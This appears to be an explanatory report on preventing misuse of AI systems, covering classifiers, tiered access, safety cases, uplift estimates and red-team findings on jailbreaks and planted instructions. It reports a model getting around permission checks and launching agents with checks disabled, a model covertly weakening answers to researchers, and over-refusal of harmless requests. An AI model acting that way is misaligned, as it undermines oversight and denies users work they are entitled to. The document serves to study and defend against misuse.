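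Other powerful parties can counter some of this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of Interest* argues that the executive branch has every incentive to catch a model that favours its developer. Similarly, a city has an incentive to catch an assistant that favours the company that built it, but much less incentive to catch one that favours the city itself. The claimant has that incentive but lacks the access needed to detect the bias.

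No choice of decision-maker removes this problem, but openness reduces it. People can dispute a limit or loyalty that the developer has published, or switch to another provider if they have the choice, but they can do neither if it is hidden. Similarly, the city might be able to defend searching the claimant's questions for signs of fraud, and voters might even approve. But unless it tells her before she asks about the weekend job, she will be relying on the system for advice without knowing that the city already uses it to look for fraud.

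## Safeguards against repurposing and their cost to legitimate users

A developer or city that has decided which uses to exclude still has to prevent them. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models, sorts the measures for doing so into three types in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. *Access safeguards* keep people with harmful aims from using a system. *System safeguards* stop people who can use it from getting harmful behaviour out of it. *Maintenance safeguards* keep the other two effective as attackers find new methods. The scheme does not cover theft of the model, though a thief with a copy could run it without most of these protections.

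### How the main safeguards work

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary developer that combines most of the common measures. One is *refusal training*, in which the developer writes down what the model should not help with and trains it to decline such requests. The model then needs no extra software to refuse, but it can judge a request only from the conversation. If a clerk asks the benefits assistant for a neighbour's new address and says he has a letter to send her, the model cannot check his story.

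*Classifiers* are separate AI systems that sort text into allowed and blocked. An input classifier reads each request before the model does. An output classifier reads the request and the answer together, so it can block a dangerous answer to a question that looked innocent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a two-stage version for hacking requests. A *probe*, which examines the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, screens all traffic. The system sends whatever the probe flags to a second language model, then combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation.

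*Identity checks*, an access safeguard, make bans worth imposing because a banned user can't simply open another account. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. In the worst cases, a person reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities.

*Patching* is the main maintenance safeguard. The same developer pays people who report *jailbreaks*, which are ways of wording or arranging requests to get past the safeguards. It also buys them on the black market if the price falls to what an amateur criminal might pay. It adds each jailbreak to the training data and updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours.

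Agents also need limits on what they can do, which Pan and colleagues recommend enforcing with separate software. For agents that can take sensitive actions in cybersecurity, OpenAI advises developers to hold risky actions until a person approves them and to block actions the software can't review. In the benefits office, the assistant could be allowed to read only the file open on the clerk's screen, and the payment check could pass any new account number to a clerk. The model might still follow an instruction hidden in a payslip, but no money would go to a new account until a clerk had phoned the claimant. If one payment in 50 goes to a new account, the clerks make 1,000 calls a year. That is far less work than approving all 50,000 payments, and they are more likely to take each call seriously.

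These limits work only if the agent cannot get around them. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it launched other agents with the checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task.

The table shows how far each safeguard works against the four kinds of people who might repurpose a system.

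| Safeguard | User | Insider | Outsider | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stops open requests, and some disguised ones | Same as for a user | Sometimes resists planted instructions | Can retrain the model |
| Classifiers | Stop many requests | Stop those made through the ordinary interface | Catch some planted instructions | Can switch them off |
| Identity checks and bans | Deter users and slow their return | Do little, since the account is genuine | Do nothing if the attack needs no account | Sets the rules |
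| Patching | Closes known methods | Closes known methods | Closes known methods | Chooses what to patch |
| Narrow permissions | Limit the damage | Limit anyone who cannot change them | Limit the damage | Can widen them |
| Human approval | Stops what the approver notices | Works if someone else approves | Stops what the approver notices | Can choose the approver |

### When the owner is the threat

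Most of these safeguards do not restrain a model's owner, because the owner operates them. Anthropic, for example, has a "helpful-only" version of its model without any safeguards, which it uses in testing. That use is legitimate, but any developer that controls a model's training can make such a version for other purposes, and no technical measure in the table stops it. A deployer that rents a model, such as the city, has less freedom because it cannot switch off the classifiers its developer uses to restrain it.

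The proposed checks against repurposing by insiders are mostly institutional. One is *separation of duties*, which means that nobody can both make a change and approve it. The edit that led Grok to bring up South Africa in unrelated replies bypassed xAI's review process. That would have been harder if the software had rejected any edit that a second person hadn't approved. Requiring a second person's approval helps against a rogue employee, and against an executive if the second person is free to refuse.

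*Logging* deters an owner only if the owner cannot alter the log and someone independent reads it. The city could send its auditor a record of every change to the assistant's instructions and every search across claimants' files. The auditor would then find out if the city began searching claimants' questions for signs of fraud, though perhaps only after it had happened.

A third proposal, from *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025), is to design agents that refuse to break important laws even when the people they work for tell them to. Such agents would be harder to use in a coup. Anthropic tests for something similar when it measures whether its models willingly help to plan a coup or to spy on people for political reasons.

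Following a lawful order can still betray the people who relied on the system, as the sharing of Medicaid data showed. A model also has trouble checking who is giving an order and with what authority. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. Since an owner can retrain the model, its refusals protect the public only if someone outside the organisation can confirm which version is running.

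### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests but also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Among ten million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so it raises about 100 false alarms for each true one. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and w the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, the probability that a flagged request is harmful is

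hc / (hc + (1 − h)w)

which here is just under 1%. A higher catch rate would barely change this, since the classifier already misses only one harmful request. Lowering w helps much more. At 0.01% there are about ten false alarms for each true one, and at 0.001% about one.

A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. If it examines only the 10,099 flagged requests, clears 99% of the harmless ones and keeps 95% of the harmful ones, about 100 false alarms and 94 true ones remain. Because it runs on only one request in 1,000, it can be expensive per request without adding much to the total cost. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because different classifiers often flag the same harmless requests.

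Blocking can be reasonable even if 99% of alarms are false. If a filter stops about 100 harmful requests and wrongly blocks 10,000 legitimate ones, at a cost to each sender of 50 cents, the total is $5,000, or about $50 for each harmful request stopped. That is worth paying to stop requests for help with attacks on hospitals, but not to stop requests for rude poems.

Banning a user requires stronger evidence than blocking a request. If 0.1% of harmless requests trigger a false alarm and the alarms are independent, an honest user who sends 1,000 requests a month has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm that month and an 8% chance of three or more. The alarms probably aren't independent, because some people's ordinary work looks dangerous. A toxicologist or a security engineer might trigger several false alarms in a morning, which is a good reason to have a person review the record before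 a ban.

### Measured refusals and running costs

Anthropic tested how often its models refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and how often they respond to harmful requests without helping with the harm. It ran the tests through its API without a system prompt, and also with the system prompt used on its consumer site, Claude.ai.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely: direct access | Same: Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused: direct access | Same: Claude.ai |
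|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

With the instructions, Fable 5.1's rate of unsafe responses fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, while its refusal rate for harmless requests rose by about a third of a percentage point. The tradeoff varies between models. On Claude.ai, Sonnet 5 refused more than four times as many harmless requests as Fable 5.1 and still handled slightly fewer harmful ones safely.

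These rates are weak evidence of how often customers are blocked, because Anthropic ran the tests without the classifiers it uses in production, which cause many of the complaints. SC Media reported that when Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, one security researcher said it rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", and another said that asking it to write secure code set off the safeguards. These are anecdotes, but Anthropic also says that it blocks many requests it knows are probably harmless. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic calls this a "safety margin", because a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

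The safety margin was widest in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked rather than delay its release by weeks or months. In August the company retrained the classifier that blocks these queries, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. People can now ask about symptoms and lab results, but the classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. In these fields, the subject of a query doesn't show whether its purpose is harmful. The blood pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

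Safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI monitors its model GPT-6 Astra for unwanted behaviour whenever a customer's agent uses tools, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the compute required as "significant". Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reported that Anthropic's early classifier design increased the compute needed to run a model by 23.7% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a two-stage design that used one-fortieth of the compute of a single large classifier and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, that design would still refuse about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one.

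### Different safeguards for different people

A thief may ask an AI system to write an *exploit*, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, but so may a tester hired by a bank. Anthropic classes such work as "high-risk dual use" and says that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing it and under what authorisation. Because a classifier's only input is text, developers have turned to *tiered access*, which places fewer restrictions on people who pass a check.

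In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights (the numbers fixed by training) and differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but most interfaces redirect requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 when the hacking classifiers flag them. Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost exactly like the older model on hacking tasks. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is only for vetted people and organisations. At release, it was available only to certain organisations in the United States, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

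Anthropic also offers all its enterprise customers a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. The product runs on Mythos 5.1 but lets customers use that stronger model only for this defensive task.

OpenAI gives users different levels of access to GPT-6 Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version can review code for security flaws and repair them, but refuses to write exploits that demonstrate a flaw. OpenAI first gave full access to a small group that included the US government and companies protecting critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). It declined to name the companies, and plans to admit more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. It has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

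Vetting users can reduce risk even if the classifier gets no better at identifying harmful requests. Suppose one in 100 members of the public who ask for an exploit intends harm, compared with one in 10,000 vetted professionals. Answering 10,000 such requests would then help with 100 attacks if they came from the public, but only one if they came from vetted professionals.

But insiders at a vetted organisation may misuse its access, and its passwords can leak. The organisation may also be an owner or a government with its own reasons to repurpose the system, which an identity check will not reveal. Vetting also excludes some honest defenders, such as a volunteer who maintains free software or a hospital in a country the programme does not cover. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading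 models.

### When safeguards make a system less predictable

A safeguard that makes a system harder to repurpose can also make it less predictable for honest users. The harm to them depends largely on whether they can see when the safeguard has been triggered. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 50 of the benefits office's 50,000 claims each year. If the assistant shows the clerks which claims were flagged, they decide those claims themselves and the office gains $70 a claim instead of $75, so the safeguard costs it $250 a year. If the software silently passes the claims to a weaker model that is right only 80% of the time, and clerks catch half the errors as usual, the office loses $105 on each claim instead of gaining $75, so the same 50 false alarms cost it $9,000 a year.

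When Anthropic released Fable 5, it had the model deliberately weaken its answers to requests that seemed to be about building the most advanced AI models, without telling the user (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

The small figure would have reassured few of the people affected, because the requests came mostly from AI research. A researcher could have received weakened answers all week while millions of other users noticed nothing. She also could not have trusted her own tests of the model, since the safeguard might have caused a poor result. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". Jeremy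 Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do such research.

Anthropic reversed the policy within days and apologised, and flagged requests now go visibly to an older model. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it takes longer to make robust, while an invisible one can be narrower, with very few false positives, and ready sooner. That is a real advantage, but it depends on users being unable to tell when the safeguard has acted, which is also why it is so damaging to reliance.

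OpenAI has also sent requests to another model. Its *Cyber Safety* says that if automated systems mistake a customer's work for an attack, they may send it to GPT-5.2 instead of the model the customer chose. Telling the customer about the switch helps, but it doesn't make the substitute as good as the chosen model. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its classifiers on, conversations that moved to an older model showed slightly worse behaviour on several measures, although the older model was also less able to help an attacker.

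Adding a safeguard can also make a customer's tests out of date, even if the model itself doesn't change. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government restricted foreigners' access to the model. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone and restored it on July 1, nearly three weeks later. By then it had added a classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests in routine coding. A customer's tests from early June would therefore overstate how likely the service was to finish her work.

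Longer tasks are more likely to trigger a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate requests, an agent that makes 200 such requests to complete a job has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. A false alarm can ruin the job unless the agent can continue with another model or hand over to a person.

One reply is that a visible refusal need not count as a failure. Pan and colleagues similarly count it as a success when a system passes on a case it cannot support. A deployer can measure how often its own tasks trigger a refusal and arrange for a person to take over. This works well for rent claims but less well for a hospital's security team during an attack at night, when the delay may do as much harm as a wrong answer.

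Another reply is that honest users need the safeguards too, because a system that others can redirect is unpredictable. This is true of protection against planted instructions and limits on an agent's permissions. It is less true of a biology classifier, which protects people from biological weapons but doesn't make the system's answers to a toxicologist more accurate. The classifier burdens her for the sake of other people's safety. That can be fair, but the developer should tell her about the burden and keep it as small as possible.

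The conflict also shrinks as a system's purpose narrows. A general chatbot has to distinguish dangerous biology questions from harmless ones, while the benefits assistant can decline both. The city loses almost nothing by blocking everything unrelated to benefits, as long as a claimant who mentions her medication can still get an answer about her rent.

### Models that anyone can download

A customer who wants a system that never changes without notice can run an *open-weight* model, whose developer lets people download the weights. Nobody can switch her to another model or suspend her account. But downloading the weights also removes most of the developer's safeguards. Classifiers, identity checks and bans run on the developer's computers, so they do not come with the download, and the developer cannot force anyone to install a patch. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but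 people can undo it by training the model further on examples of the answers they want.

If the city downloads a model, it can still build its own filters, permissions and approvals around it. These safeguards protect the city's claimants as well as they would with a rented model, as long as the city maintains them. But they don't stop someone else from downloading the same model and using it to plan a fraud.

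Some proposals for open-weight models therefore try to build the protection into the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from which they had removed text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. However, they could still use the dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool. Filtering is also less suited to skills than to knowledge, because a model that learns to find flaws in code in order to repair them also learns most of what it needs to find them for an attacker.

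Developers can also decide whether to release a model by testing it with its safeguards removed, since a determined attacker will have that version. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models, by training them to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. Another option is to release a model first to a few testers, or only through the developer's own servers, and publish the weights later. Until the weights are published, the developer can still withdraw the model.

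Clymer and colleagues also mention the argument that open-weight models may offset their danger by making society more resilient, though they leave it outside their safety case. For example, defenders could use the models to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. How well this works depends on how quickly people install the fixes, and an equivalent defense against biological weapons is harder to identify.

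Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on hosted models can achieve. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, it found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. One was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. An attacker whom Fable 5 refused could have switched to that model, but the new classifier would still have delayed any honest programmer it blocked by mistake. Anthropic now says it aims to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and to let it find more of the flaws that they can. Anthropic will have to adjust that limit each time someone publishes a stronger model.

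## How resistance to misuse is tested

Developers that keep changing their safeguards need to check that they still work, and many report the result as a rate over a fixed set of requests, as they would for accuracy. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the model answered almost none of the harmful chat requests in the company's set, and at most 2% when testers added jailbreaks. It did worse as an agent, complying with 30% of the tasks in AgentHarm, a set of harmful jobs for agents. In AgentDojo, which tests resistance to planted instructions, 33% of attacks succeeded. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests for hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

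Such rates are useful for comparing two versions of a model against the same attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes one such use, checking that the new model withstands jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. But the rates are of little help in predicting how well the model will resist someone looking for new attacks.

Suppose 1% of the possible wordings of a forbidden request get past a chatbot's safeguards. A person who tries 300 unrelated wordings has a 95% chance of finding one that works. That person can then reuse it or post it online, where others can succeed on their first try. The share of harmful requests that succeed can therefore climb from 1% towards 100% without any change to the model. The rule of three does not help here, because attackers choose their cases after learning what works.

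Testers therefore measure how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards. Safes have long carried similar ratings. A TL-15 label means the door withstood 15 minutes of work with common tools, and a buyer can compare that with how often a guard walks past.

### Five steps

The AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends that developers evaluate safeguards in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom, and under what assumptions. A usage policy that forbids cyber attacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
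2. List the safeguards that are meant to achieve this.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient, from red teams, fixed sets of requests and automated attacks. Third parties should either collect some of the evidence or review it.
4. Plan to repeat the assessment regularly, because people will find new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, write down why, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

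The first step is to state a requirement that a tester could show to be false. It is easy to write one that is too vague, such as "The assistant is secure." The benefits office could instead require that no document a claimant uploads can cause a payment to a new account before a clerk has phoned the claimant. A single such payment would show that the assistant fails the requirement.

The five steps don't establish how much effort it should take to get past the safeguards. Safeguards that take a red team 50 hours to defeat might stop all vandals but no spies.

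### The requests and the red team

Clymer, Weinbaum, Kirk and colleagues try to answer that question with a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. They want to show that an assistant, with its safeguards, adds less than some threshold T to the harm expected each year. T could be a number of deaths or a sum of money. They assume that the assistant would be dangerous without safeguards. If it weren't, the developer could simply argue that the assistant is unable to help cause harm.

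Testing starts with a set of harmful requests written by experts on the particular harm. The requests cover every stage of causing that harm, in the proportions that a real misuser would need. The team that builds the safeguards must not see them, or it could tune the safeguards to the test. Some requests are too dangerous to show even to a red team, so the developer may use milder substitutes if it can show that its safeguards respond to both in the same way.

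A red team then tries to get useful answers. Its members may start with the easiest request, word it however they like, split it up, and use jailbreaks they find or buy. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). The developer pays contractors a wage plus a bonus for success, drops those who do much worse than the others, and hires no one who owns its shares. It also runs a public competition that pays only for results.

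The test plots each member's requests fulfilled against hours spent. The shape of the curve matters as much as its height. If every request takes four hours, the curve is a straight line. If a member spends seven hours finding a *universal jailbreak*, which works on almost any request, the curve is flat for seven hours and then nearly vertical.

Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer measures the delay they cause separately. In the main test, the system notifies a red-team member when it would have banned her and adds hours to her total. To find out how many hours to add, a second team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure to account for illegal methods that the second team can't use.

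The test also has to adjust how often the developer patches. A red team with a new jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon, before the next daily patch. A real misuser would get much less from the jailbreak in that time, because they have to act on each answer before the next one is useful. In the test, the developer therefore patches after every three fulfilled requests as well as daily, assuming that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day.

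### From hours to risk

The *uplift model* turns these hours into an estimate of harm. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the damage from a successful one, and p(t) the chance of success after an attempt lasting time t. Let f(t) describe how long misusers are willing to keep trying, which Clymer and colleagues call their willingness to pay. The expected harm per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

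The developer works this out for a world without the assistant and for one with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift. (The paper's formula for the world without the assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant. This must be a slip, because the uplift would then never be above zero.)

Experts estimate a, D, f and the success curve without the assistant. They use tests of the model's dangerous abilities to estimate the curve for the unprotected assistant, p_pre. The red team's results then give the curve for the safeguarded one, p_post:

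p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is a number of requests, Q is how many a misuser makes per day when nothing stops him, and E(r) is the time he needs to get r requests past the safeguards. The safeguards change only how long he takes, not what he can eventually achieve.

In an invented example, a developer fears that novices will use its assistant to attack hospital billing systems. Its red team spends 240 hours getting the assistant to fulfill 60 requests, or four hours each. The system would have banned a team member after every 20 requests, and getting a new account takes 40 hours, which adds two hours per request. A novice who would otherwise make two requests per eight-hour day therefore needs 12 extra hours, or one and a half working days, for each day's progress. In 30 days he gets as far as he would have in 12 days without safeguards.

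| Novice gives up after | Share of novices | Equivalent days without safeguards | Success: no assistant | Success: unprotected assistant | Success: safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 12 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 90 days | 30% | 36 | 1% | 8% | 1.5% |
| 180 days | 10% | 72 | 4% | 20% | 6% |
| Average | | | 0.76% | 5% | 1.17% |

With 20 attempts a year and $10 million of damage per success, the expected harm is $1.52 million a year without the assistant, $10 million with the assistant but no safeguards, and $2.34 million with the safeguarded assistant. The safeguards cut the uplift from $8.48 million to $0.82 million. If T is $1 million, the developer may release the safeguarded assistant.

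The model rests on six simplifying assumptions, some of which Clymer and colleagues acknowledge are false. One is that the number of attempts is fixed, but an assistant that makes an attack look feasible may tempt people who would not otherwise have tried. Five extra attempts a year would raise the uplift in the example to $1.4 million, even with no change in how well the safeguards work.

### Three policies and a tree of claims

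The estimate goes out of date as people find new jailbreaks, so the developer also commits to three policies. It tests before release and holds back any assistant whose estimated risk is above T. It keeps the red team working for as long as the assistant is in use. If the estimate begins to rise towards T, the developer reduces the risk within a month, by restricting access if nothing else works.

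The safety case sets out the whole argument as a tree, in which the indented claims support the one above them:

- The assistant does not raise the risk above T.
  - It could do so only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
  - On that route, the risk stays below T if the developer keeps the safeguards and follows the policies.
    - The developer corrects any problem within a month of identifying it.
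    - The tests give a cautious estimate of the risk a month ahead. This requires representative requests, test safeguards no stronger than the real ones, a red team abler than the misusers, and a model that behaves the same in tests as in use.
    - The current estimate is below T.
  - The developer keeps the safeguards in place.

The tree lets a critic say which claim she rejects, which is harder with a system card that lists forty test results. It also makes clear how much depends on judgement. "Expert assessment" is the evidence that there is only one route to harm, that the requests are representative, and that the numbers in the uplift model are conservative. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but still prefer it to no model. This seems right as long as nobody quotes the final figure without the assumptions.

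AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one path among several. Another is to make society more resilient to misuse.

### What red teams have found

AISI, one of the few organisations that publish attack times, has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But jailbreaking now takes more effort. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the earlier system to answer requests about biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the later one.

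The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement, but two systems are a small basis for a trend. The expert also defeated the earlier system with a method that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing it. The expert had to develop a new method for the later system.

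Progress has been uneven, because it depends mostly on what developers choose to protect. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of AISI's red team, reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found that simple, publicly available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. More capable models were hardly more robust, since differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. A customer therefore can't assume that a capable model is hard to misuse, or that a model with biology safeguards will resist being used for fraud.

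Developers may since have begun to improve safeguards on other subjects. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies' team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then the newest ChatGPT.

Six or seven hours is a very short delay for someone prepared to work for months. If a universal jailbreak took a day to find and then kept working, the misusers in the billing example would lose one day each, and the uplift would return to almost $8.5 million. If the developer patched every jailbreak within a day, a misuser who needed seven hours to find each new one would make about half his normal progress. So the time to a first success is not very informative unless the developer also reports how long a jailbreak lasts. The six or seven hours are also experts' times, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer.

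Hours of human work may also become a poorer measure of resistance. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software searches for jailbreaks, testers need to measure how much computing it uses and how many suspicious requests it makes before the developer bans the account.

### How much the model would help

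A weak safeguard does little harm if the model can't help people do anything dangerous. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should directly measure uplift, the ability a model adds, by comparing what people can do with an AI model with what they can do with conventional tools.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models help novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic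 sequence, using a harmless virus.

The main outcome measured was the share of people who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The models may still have helped. With only nine successes in all, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on less demanding measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with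 a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often supplied wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and novices have trouble spotting such errors. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at cell culture.

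AISI's results look quite different. In its study, non-experts who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would correspond to 54% of the AI group. The two results are compatible because writing good instructions and carrying them out are different skills. Estimates of uplift based on written work alone may therefore be misleading.

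The trial gives roughly one point, at 156 hours of work, on each of two success curves in the uplift model, one for people without an assistant and one for people with an unprotected assistant. Even those points cover only part of the process, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked participants to combine the steps. Since then, models have improved and users have had more practice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

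### Whether red teams match real misusers

The safety case requires red-team members to be more capable, on average, than individual novices. This is easy to believe, because few criminals have the kind of access that AISI's testers had. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the testers had non-public access to OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, including versions of the models that don't refuse any requests.

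Misusers vastly outnumber red teams, and they share what they find. If each of 20 red-team members has a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a given month, the team has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If 100,000 members of the public are also trying, most of them for fun, and each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance, they will find about ten. The best attack available to a novice therefore depends on the luckiest of these people and very little on their average skill.

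Clymer and colleagues let the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on the black market, which covers methods people publish or sell but not those a small group keeps to itself. A red team that hopes for another contract from the developer may also try less hard than someone who stands to gain from using the system for a crime.

### Whether experts can estimate persistence

The estimate of how long attackers will persist is a guess, because safeguard tests can't measure it and no one can survey the people who will attempt a catastrophe next year. The result can depend heavily on this guess. In the billing example, suppose that 50% of the novices rather than 60% give up after 30 days, and that 20% rather than 10% last for 180 days. The uplift rises from $0.82 million to $1.2 million, and the developer may no longer release the assistant.

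The biology trial gives some idea of how well experts predict results on an easier question. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The trial was too small to rule out their prediction that AI would roughly double the success rate, but they greatly overestimated how well novices would do in both groups.

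Errors in that direction make a safety case more cautious, but a developer can't count on them. In the same trial, novices were much better at cell culture than the researchers had expected. A better policy is to run the uplift model with several sets of estimates and release the assistant only if it passes with the pessimistic ones. However, Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that tests that are too cautious will "cry wolf", and developers will learn to ignore them.

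### Whether only novices matter

The safety case counts only *novices*, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It excludes experts and states on the grounds that the assistant adds little to what they can already do.

That was easier to accept with weaker models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model was not past its threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. The state-sponsored group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 was not made up of novices either.

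One capable group can account for more uplift than all the novices in the billing example. Suppose such a group makes one attempt a year, would cause $100 million of damage if it succeeded, and has a 20% chance of success without the assistant and 30% with it. The uplift is then $10 million a year in expected damage. Safeguards would reduce this only slightly, because the group can hire people to find jailbreaks and can tolerate delays. A developer that faces such groups needs a separate branch in its safety case, probably one that relies more on detecting them than on slowing them down.

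Testers can cover several kinds of attacker at once. AISI's fraud tests included versions of each scenario for a non-technical individual, a technically skilled individual and an organised group. AISI ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 14 models. It used rubrics developed with law-enforcement experts to measure whether an answer was ready to use in a fraud and whether it gathered information better than a basic web search would.

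### Whether a month is fast enough

Clymer and colleagues describe their one-month limit as arbitrary, but defend it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all safeguards. In the simulation, risk took three months to pass the threshold because misusers who had been making slow progress still needed time to finish. That lag depends on their example settings, and faster routes to harm would shorten it.

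A rough calculation for the billing example shows what speed is worth. If the safeguards fail completely once a year and the developer takes a month to restore them, the average uplift over the year is about $1.46 million, which is above the threshold. If it takes one working day, the figure is $0.85 million. (This ignores the delay before misusers benefit, so it is harsher than the simulation.)

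Developers can sometimes respond that quickly. Burges Salmon reports that the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session under certain conditions. The Center's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. However, OpenAI learned of these flaws from a government tester. A criminal with a private jailbreak has strong reason to keep it secret, and the month in the safety case begins only when the developer identifies the problem.

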